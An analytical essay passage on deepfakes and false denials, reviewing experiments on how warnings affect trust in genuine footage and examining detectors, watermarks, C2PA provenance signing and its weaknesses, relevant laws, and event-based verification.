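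Current evidence suggests that a false denial probably helps a politician against a written report and sometimes helps against a video, especially if the alternative is a damaging confession. But participants in these experiments saw one scandal followed quickly by one response, then answered questions immediately. Real politicians face repeated questions from journalists and may claim more than once that evidence is a deepfake, and the experiments didn't test the effect of either.

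The German experiment suggests that people can doubt a video even when the person in it doesn't call it fake. Participants rated whether the video had been manipulated on a scale from 1 to 7, with 4 meaning undecided. Those who saw the Republican's clip and then read his apology, in which he admitted that the video was real, gave it an average of 4.09.

### More doubt or better judgement?

People can become more suspicious of clips without getting better at telling real ones from fakes. Suppose, for example, that people judge 100 genuine clips and 100 fakes, first without a warning about deepfakes and then with one.

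| | Genuine clips accepted | Fakes accepted | Correct answers out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the warning | 80 | 40 | 140 |
| After the warning | 65 | 25 | 140 |

After the warning, people catch 15 more fakes but also reject 15 more genuine clips, so they are more suspicious but no better at telling the two apart. In an experiment that showed them only fakes, the warning would have appeared to work.

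The same shift does more harm when fakes are rare. If 50 of 1,000 clips were fake, the warned viewers would catch seven or eight more fakes but reject about 140 more genuine clips.

Some of the best-known early research can't separate these effects because it used only fakes. Vaccari and Chadwick (2020), in *Deepfakes and Disinformation*, showed 2,005 people in Britain a deepfake in which Barack Obama appears to insult Donald Trump. Two groups saw short, misleading excerpts, and a third saw the full video, which reveals that it is fake. Only 16% of all participants believed that Obama had said it, but more than a third of those who saw an excerpt weren't sure, compared with 27.5% of those who saw the full video.

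People who were unsure also trusted news on social media less. Vaccari and Chadwick concluded that deepfakes can reduce trust by creating uncertainty, but they estimated this indirect effect at only about 0.015 points on a four-point scale. The misleading excerpts had no other detectable effect on trust. Nobody saw a genuine video, so the experiment shows that a fake can leave people unsure about what it depicts, but not that fakes make people doubt real footage.

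Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022), in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, tested responses to real footage in two experiments in 2020. In the first, an actor played a politician who wanted doctors to try essential oils on cancer patients before conventional medicine. About 1,400 participants saw either the real recording or a deepfake version. Half of them also saw a warning above the video that computers could now make people "appear to say things they've never said".

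Ternovski and colleagues found that, among people who watched the deepfake, a warning raised the share who thought it was fake from 24% to 35%. The warning also made people more likely to call the real video fake, and participants couldn't tell the two versions apart with or without it. In the second experiment, the warning also made people doubt a genuine 2002 clip of Mitt Romney, a Republican, promising to protect "a woman's right to choose".

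This is the best experimental support for Chesney and Citron's prediction that educating the public about deepfakes helps liars. But it probably overstates the effect of general education, because the warning appeared directly above the clip and viewers could reasonably take it as a hint about that video. Someone who read an article about deepfakes last month has no such hint and may react less. A politician's denial is closer to the experimental warning, since it is also about one particular clip.

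A large international survey found a similar pattern without giving participants any warning. For *A Representative Study on Human Detection of Artificially Generated Media Across Countries*, Frank, Herbert and colleagues (2023) surveyed 3,002 people in the United States, Germany and China in 2022, using quotas to match each country's population. Chinese participants were more suspicious of voice recordings than Americans were, but hardly any better or worse at telling real from fake. They accepted 58% of genuine recordings as human, compared with 74% for Americans, and 55% of fakes, compared with 72%. Both groups got about half of their answers right, as they would have by guessing.

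Education can work better than a warning alone. In *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025), people who had studied a few examples caught 56% of AI-made images, up from 42%, and accepted 82% of real images, up from about 78%, so they got better at telling the two apart. A researcher writing in The Conway Daily Sun reports that written information and interactive games both made people better at spotting political deepfakes. Catching more fakes isn't enough to show better discernment, though, because people who simply became more suspicious would also catch more.

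The paradox therefore seems to apply to warnings that do not teach people what to look for. Practice with examples may avoid it, at least until new generators no longer produce the flaws that people have learned to spot.

### How often people reject genuine recordings

How often people call real material fake depends heavily on how researchers ask. The lowest figures come from three online experiments with Americans in 2023, reported in *Is Seeing Believing?* (Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues, 2026). Some participants watched an unaltered educational video about viruses and were then asked whether it had been digitally altered. Between 10% and 14% said yes, and another 36% to 43% said they didn't know.

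Adding these together, to get about half the viewers, would overstate how many doubted the genuine video. In the first and third experiments, viewers of the unaltered video rated the credibility of what it told them at about 6.2 out of 7, so most of those who didn't know whether it was altered must have believed its content anyway. "I don't know" is a reasonable answer from someone who has never thought about the question, and it is very different from the reaction to Netanyahu's coffee.

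People mistake real media for fakes more often when they know they are looking for fakes. Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, asked 87 people to judge 36 short, silent clips. Half were real, and some of the others came from Veo 3, a recent Google video generator. Participants called 36% of the real clips AI-generated, including about 52% of the real nature scenes.

In a study by Sarfraz and colleagues, participants called about 57% of the AI clips and 36% of the real ones AI-generated. Exactly half of the clips were AI-generated, but participants gave that answer less than half the time. These results don't support the researchers' conclusion that people have a general bias towards assuming that videos are synthetic. Participants misjudged many real clips because they found the task hard, and if anything they leaned slightly towards trust. Several earlier studies also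 suggest that people tend to accept material as authentic, according to *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026).

*Can You Trust What You See?* (Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef, 2026) tested 136 people on the kind of pictures submitted in consumer and insurance disputes, such as dented cars and spoiled food. The participants, who were not selected for forensic training, called 35.8% of the real photographs synthetic and missed 34.6% of the fakes. They rejected real receipts most often, at 51.3%. The slowest answers were the least accurate, probably because people spent longer on the hardest pictures.

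These errors could matter a great deal to someone whose insurer doubts a genuine receipt. But participants in both studies knew that some of the material might be AI-made, and half of it was, so they had more reason for suspicion than people looking at holiday photographs. The results therefore don't show that people now reject a third of the real images they see.

The 10% to 14% from 2023 and the 36% from 2025 also don't establish a trend, because the material, the participants and the questions all changed. Measuring a trend would require asking similar people the same questions year after year.

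People's reports of how suspicious they are don't always match their behavior. *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* asked two groups which answer they leaned towards when they couldn't decide about an image. In the group with the harder images, 89% said "AI-generated". Yet that group had answered "real" for 79% of the real images and about 60% of the AI-made ones, or roughly 70% of all its answers. Either its members seldom felt undecided, or they overstated their suspicion.

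The same objection applies to opinion polls on misinformation. De Kleer writes that Americans consider made-up news a bigger problem than climate change or racism, but people can worry about fakes in general and still believe nearly every photograph they see. They may mostly worry that other people will be fooled.

Most of these experiments also leave out the source, which viewers would often use to decide. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno cropped news banners out of their videos so that feelings about a particular outlet wouldn't affect the results. Sarfraz and colleagues used stock and archive clips, and Tan and colleagues used photographs without the surrounding facts of a dispute. This is a cleaner test of what people can see, but the rates mostly describe doubt about material with no identified source.

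Habgood-Coote and Rini disagree about whether footage from trusted outlets will keep its credibility. A high rejection rate for anonymous clips can't settle this. Researchers would need to show people the same genuine footage with and without a trusted outlet's name, and repeat the test as fakes improve. If Rini is right, the name should add less credibility each time.

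## Can provenance records restore trust?

As the experts who examined the Ghanaian campaign video found, it is harder to prove a recording genuine than to expose a fake, because a recording with no visible flaws might be a better fake. Provenance records show where a file came from and what people have done to it since, which gives someone defending a real recording some evidence that it is genuine.

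### Why a clean test result proves little

AI detectors work best on clear, high-quality files, but disputed recordings are often noisy and compressed. anlen and Wojciak describe a clip attributed to Russia's president in which a single speaker and a quiet background made the results more reliable. In a recording attributed to Georgia's president, loud music hid the traces that experts needed. Overlapping voices caused similar trouble in a supposed phone call between an Indian politician and a YouTube influencer.

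Detectors also struggle with material unlike their training data. Some couldn't analyse a leaked Cambodian recording because they didn't support Khmer, as anlen (2025) reports in *Five Real-World Failures Expose Need for Effective Detection of AI-Generated Media*. Others failed on walkie-talkie audio from Sudan. In Mexico, public tools gave conflicting answers about two versions of a picture that supposedly showed the president with the drug lord El Chapo. More advanced tools settled the matter, but few local journalists have access to them. WITNESS uses these cases to argue for better detectors, so the cases can't be used to estimate an error rate. They do show that a detector may find nothing because it can't handle the file.

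A watermark is a signal hidden in AI-made content so that software can later recognise it. Google and OpenAI both put Google's SynthID watermark in images from their generators, according to *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* by Wu, Li and colleagues (2026). TechTrendsKE's *Apple Adopts SynthID to Label AI-Generated Photos in iOS 27* (2026) reports that Apple is adopting it too. Finding a watermark can help expose a fake, as it did in July 2026 when Google's detector helped debunk a photograph of a US senator in hospital. But a picture without a watermark may still be fake, because some generators don't add one and people can remove it.

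A watermark on a picture isn't conclusive either. In *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), Microsoft researchers warn of "reversal" attacks that make authentic content look synthetic. A false AI signal on a genuine photograph would give a liar better support for denying it than their word alone.

### How a signed photograph works

The main system for proving where a file came from is an open standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which technology and media companies founded in 2021. The public name for its records is Content Credentials. Suppose a news photographer takes a picture of a flooded street with a camera that supports them:

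1. The camera computes a hash, a short string of characters derived from the file. Changing a single pixel, as Poynter notes, is enough to break the match.
2. It puts the hash in a manifest, a record that can also include the device, the time and any edits. It signs the manifest with a private key, a secret number stored in the camera. Anyone can check the signature with a matching public key, and a certificate identifies whose key it is.
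3. A picture editor crops the photograph. The editing software computes a new hash, adds the crop to the history and signs this step with its own key.
4. A reader's software recomputes the hash, checks the signatures and looks up the certificate on a list of trusted signers.

C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) distinguishes a "valid" result, where nobody has tampered with the record or the content, from a "trusted" one, where the signer is also on C2PA's list. A result of "no Content Credentials found" means the file never had a record or lost it before being checked.

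When a photograph's provenance record passes verification, the reader can see who signed it and that nobody has changed the protected parts of the file since. She still can't know from the record whether somebody staged the scene or whether the caption names the right town. As Young and colleagues put it, trust in the content still depends on trust in the signer. An AI-made picture can also carry valid credentials, which should state that AI made it.

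The provenance standard lets a camera leave some data outside the signature so that people can remove it for privacy. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) changed the location recorded in a photograph from Google's Pixel 10 Pro, and an approved checking tool displayed the false location without a warning. The location may be the main thing in dispute when the photograph shows a flood, for example.

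### Who uses it

Leica sold the first C2PA camera in 2023, according to Fstoppers' *What Is Truth in a Post-Photography World?*, and Nikon, Sony and Fujifilm have also added support. Sony launched a system for video in October 2025, but as of December 2026 its service for individual photographers covers only still images, according to Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution*.

Support on phones is less consistent. Google's Pixel 10 attaches credentials to every photograph from its own camera app, as Lynch and Hanna (2025) explain in *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust*. Samsung added them to Galaxy S25 photographs only if the user had edited them with AI, a choice that PetaPixel's *Thanks to a Disjointed Rollout, C2PA Content Credentials Look Stuck* (2025) calls "extremely misguided". Samsung's approach helps to identify altered photographs but doesn't help someone show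 that an ordinary one is genuine.

OpenAI and Adobe's Firefly attach credentials to their AI-made images. LinkedIn and YouTube display these credentials. TikTok uses them to label AI content and joined C2PA's steering committee in July 2026.

C2PA announced in February 2026 that more than 6,000 members and affiliates had "live applications" of Content Credentials. Fstoppers gives that figure for the membership of the Content Authenticity Initiative, which promotes the standard, so it is probably more a count of supporters than of working products. By 14 May, 54 products from 31 companies had passed C2PA's conformance programme. That number understates use because the programme began only in June 2025, has a queue and is optional.

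A signed provenance record can't help viewers if it is removed before they see it, which can happen when someone takes a screenshot or a platform re-encodes an upload. Young and colleagues recommend that platforms let users download the full record or explore it with other tools. Wu and colleagues want AI companies to publish figures on how often records survive, along with the number of files those figures are based on. A watermark hidden in the picture can also point to a stored copy of the record, so that software can recover it after a platform strips the original.

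### When the signature is wrong

Adam Horshack showed that a Nikon Z6 III could sign an AI-made image as if the camera had taken it. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025, which meant that no one should trust signatures made with it any longer. But months later, Golaszewski and colleagues found that one approved checking tool still reported the signature as valid while another reported it as invalid, and neither reported the revocation. The standard makes checking for revoked certificates optional. In August 2026, Buchanan's *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* presented an AI image that passed as an unedited Pixel photograph, and a fake video that YouTube labelled "captured with a camera".

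Genuine images that fail verification may contribute more to deep doubt than forgeries that pass. Arizona's Secretary of State used C2PA in a pilot project, and one of its images passed verification in January 2025 but failed a year later, although the file hadn't changed. Golaszewski and colleagues attribute such failures partly to expired certificates, and note that US law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months. A politician who wanted to deny such a photograph could now point to an official tool that fails to verify it. Revoking a certificate that signed both forged and genuine pictures also casts doubt on the genuine ones.

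Golaszewski and colleagues conclude that nobody should yet rely on C2PA for journalism or legal evidence. This seems right for a signature on its own, but too strict if it means that a court should ignore a signature that agrees with the other evidence. Google and C2PA have adopted some of the group's suggestions, but version 2.4 of the standard, released in April 2026, addressed none of the group's remaining concerns.

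Apple (2026) has built a separate system, Apple Reference Image, for the main camera of the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max. Apple argues that C2PA cameras sign too late, after software has processed the picture. In its system, the sensor signs the raw pixels. The phone gets one secure timestamp before the shot and another after it, which proves that the photo was taken between them. Apple's servers then turn the raw data into a viewable picture, using software that outside experts can inspect. If someone produces a forgery, Apple can revoke that one photo or everything from the same sensor, according to passages that Tsai (2026) quotes in *Apple Reference Image*.

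Critics quoted in InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) object that someone could still photograph a fake image on a screen. Sony tries to prevent this by checking that the subject is three-dimensional. Apple's system also works only if the photographer chooses a special mode, which a bystander who suddenly sees a shooting probably won't think to do.

### What the law requires

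Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act took effect on 2 August 2026. Companies whose AI systems were already on the market had until 2 December to add machine-readable marks to their output. A voluntary code of practice published in June sets out how to comply. These rules cover AI-made content, so they may make fakes made with law-abiding companies' systems easier to recognise, but they don't give genuine recordings any proof of origin.

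California's AB 853, as enacted in 2025, addresses genuine recordings. From January 2027, it requires large platforms to show users any available provenance data. Makers of cameras and phones must offer to embed this data in recordings made on devices first produced for sale in the state from January 2028. Older phones, which this requirement doesn't cover, will stay in use long after that.

### The problem of unsigned recordings

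Signing can make genuine recordings without a signature less believable. The invented example from the first section shows how. Of 1,000 recordings, 100 are fake, and the detector catches 80% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of genuine files. Suppose nobody manages to sign a fake, and people start signing genuine recordings:

| Share of genuine recordings signed | Genuine, unsigned and unflagged | Fake and unflagged | Chance that an unsigned, unflagged recording is genuine |
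|---|---|---|---|
| None | 855 | 20 | 98% |
| 50% | about 428 | 20 | 96% |
| 80% | 171 | 20 | 90% |
| 95% | about 43 | 20 | 68% |

With 80% signed, 720 genuine recordings gain near-certain proof of origin. But reasonable doubt about the unsigned ones rises from about 2% to about 10%, though neither the number of fakes nor the behavior of the people who made the unsigned recordings has changed. The harm to people who don't sign is small at first and grows quickly once nearly everyone else does.

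C2PA advises users to treat content with missing credentials "cautiously". Young and colleagues, whose employer helped to found C2PA, acknowledge the risk that people will discredit authentic media that lacks provenance records. The people most at risk include witnesses with old or cheap phones and people whose footage has passed through messaging apps, while others have good reason not to sign their footage.

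But the calculation applies only when viewers know nothing about a recording except that it's unsigned. If a video comes from a town where nobody's phone can sign, the missing signature isn't evidence of whether it's genuine. The chance that it's genuine goes back to 98%, provided fakes make up no more than 10% of the videos from that town. A journalist can reason this way, but someone scrolling past a clip with no badge usually can't, because she doesn't know what phone it came from.

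Anonymity is harder to deal with. Masnick recounts a scenario from a WITNESS report in which a documentary filmmaker gives her name, email address and country while installing C2PA software. Later she wants to send footage of corporate wrongdoing to reporters without revealing who she is. According to Fortune (2025), the World Privacy Forum has warned that provenance data can link to commercial, government or biometric identity systems. These are warnings about what could happen, and WITNESS still supports provenance. At the launch of its report, described in WITNESS's *Trustworthy by Design*, spokesman Jacobo Castellanos called provenance "a key tool for reclaiming trust".

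Supporters reply that a signature needn't name anybody. Paquin (2026), in *Privacy for C2PA signers*, describes methods that range from pseudonyms to full anonymity. In one example, a photographer documenting human rights abuses wants to show that she works for a news agency, and the agency wants to be unable to identify her in case a government demands her name. The C2PA standard also lets people redact parts of a record. Apple promises that nobody outside the company can tell whether two reference images came from the same phone.

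These methods could protect many witnesses, but an anonymous signature also gives viewers less information for judging a picture. It can show that the picture came from a real camera, but not whether the photographer is honest.

### How people read the labels

In *Signals of Provenance*, Ide, Park and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 sighted people and 13 who were blind or had low vision while they looked at posts on YouTube, TikTok and Instagram. Both groups frequently overlooked the platforms' AI labels and relied more on titles and comments. Screen readers can't always read the labels, which was an added problem for blind participants. The study also cites earlier research in which people confused a reliable record of a file's origin with the truth of its content.

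An AI label can also lower trust in accurate material. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) reviews an experiment in which labels made people trust headlines less, even true ones, because participants assumed AI had written the whole text. A photographer who uses AI to remove dust spots from a real news picture might face the same reaction. Young and colleagues suggest showing viewers where a picture was edited, which would let them see that the change was trivial.

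Warning labels on some items also make people find unlabelled ones more credible, according to research reviewed in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026). The effect persists even after researchers explain the labelling policy. Labelling fakes could therefore make all unlabelled recordings more credible, including any fakes that were missed. Labelling genuine recordings should instead make unlabelled ones less credible, if viewers reason as in the table above.

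Most of this evidence concerns warnings about AI or falsehood, and some of it concerns text. It is weak evidence about whether a badge on the real video of Netanyahu's café visit would have persuaded anyone who doubted it. People who thought the level of his coffee looked suspicious might well have doubted the certificate too.

### Checking the event instead of the file

Wu and colleagues argue that people making important decisions should check whether the event shown in a picture happened. A bank should look for a payment in its own ledger instead of trusting a screenshot. A newsroom should contact witnesses, work out where a video was filmed and look for independent footage.

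An accurate provenance record doesn't show that the claim made with a file is true. Chinese authorities detained a person for publishing a fabricated video of a bridge collapse in Chongqing even though the post carried an AI label. The label correctly described the file, but the post's claim about the bridge was false. A genuine video with a false caption would likewise pass every signature check.

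Checking the event also works for unsigned recordings, including all those made before signing existed. It doesn't depend on keeping secret keys safe inside millions of phones. The Ghanaian candidate's speech had a large crowd, a sign-language interpreter and several cameras filming from different angles. anlen considered this almost impossible to fake. In Netanyahu's case, the café's own photographs were better evidence than the contradictory detector scores.

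But checking an image against other evidence takes time. In May 2023 a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon coincided with a brief fall in the stock market before officials denied it. The other evidence must also be independent. Newer image generators can keep faces and objects consistent across many pictures, so several fakes may seem to confirm one another. Edwards's advice to look for other angles is sound only if different people filmed them. And a newsroom's check won't reassure a viewer who distrusts all newsrooms.

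Signatures can help with some of this by keeping the source attached to a recording. Habgood-Coote's view that trust depends on the source assumes that viewers know the source, but clips often reach them through strangers' accounts. If a news agency's signature is still attached, a viewer can confirm that the agency published the clip and that nobody has altered it since. Government Communications' *Content Credentials* explains how the British government is trying this with some of its own content.

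An agency can also check a witness's video and then sign it, because C2PA lets a signer add a record later with its own statements about the file's origin. The witness can stay anonymous and use an old phone, while the agency risks its reputation by vouching for the video. Golaszewski and colleagues similarly recommend linking C2PA to fact-checking services and original sources.

A public speech usually has enough witnesses to make a signature unnecessary. A leaked conversation like Ardol's may have no witnesses except the people who want to deny it, so a signature proving that a real device recorded it at a particular time would be much more useful. But whoever leaks such a recording has the strongest reason to hide, and could safely use a signature only if it was anonymous.
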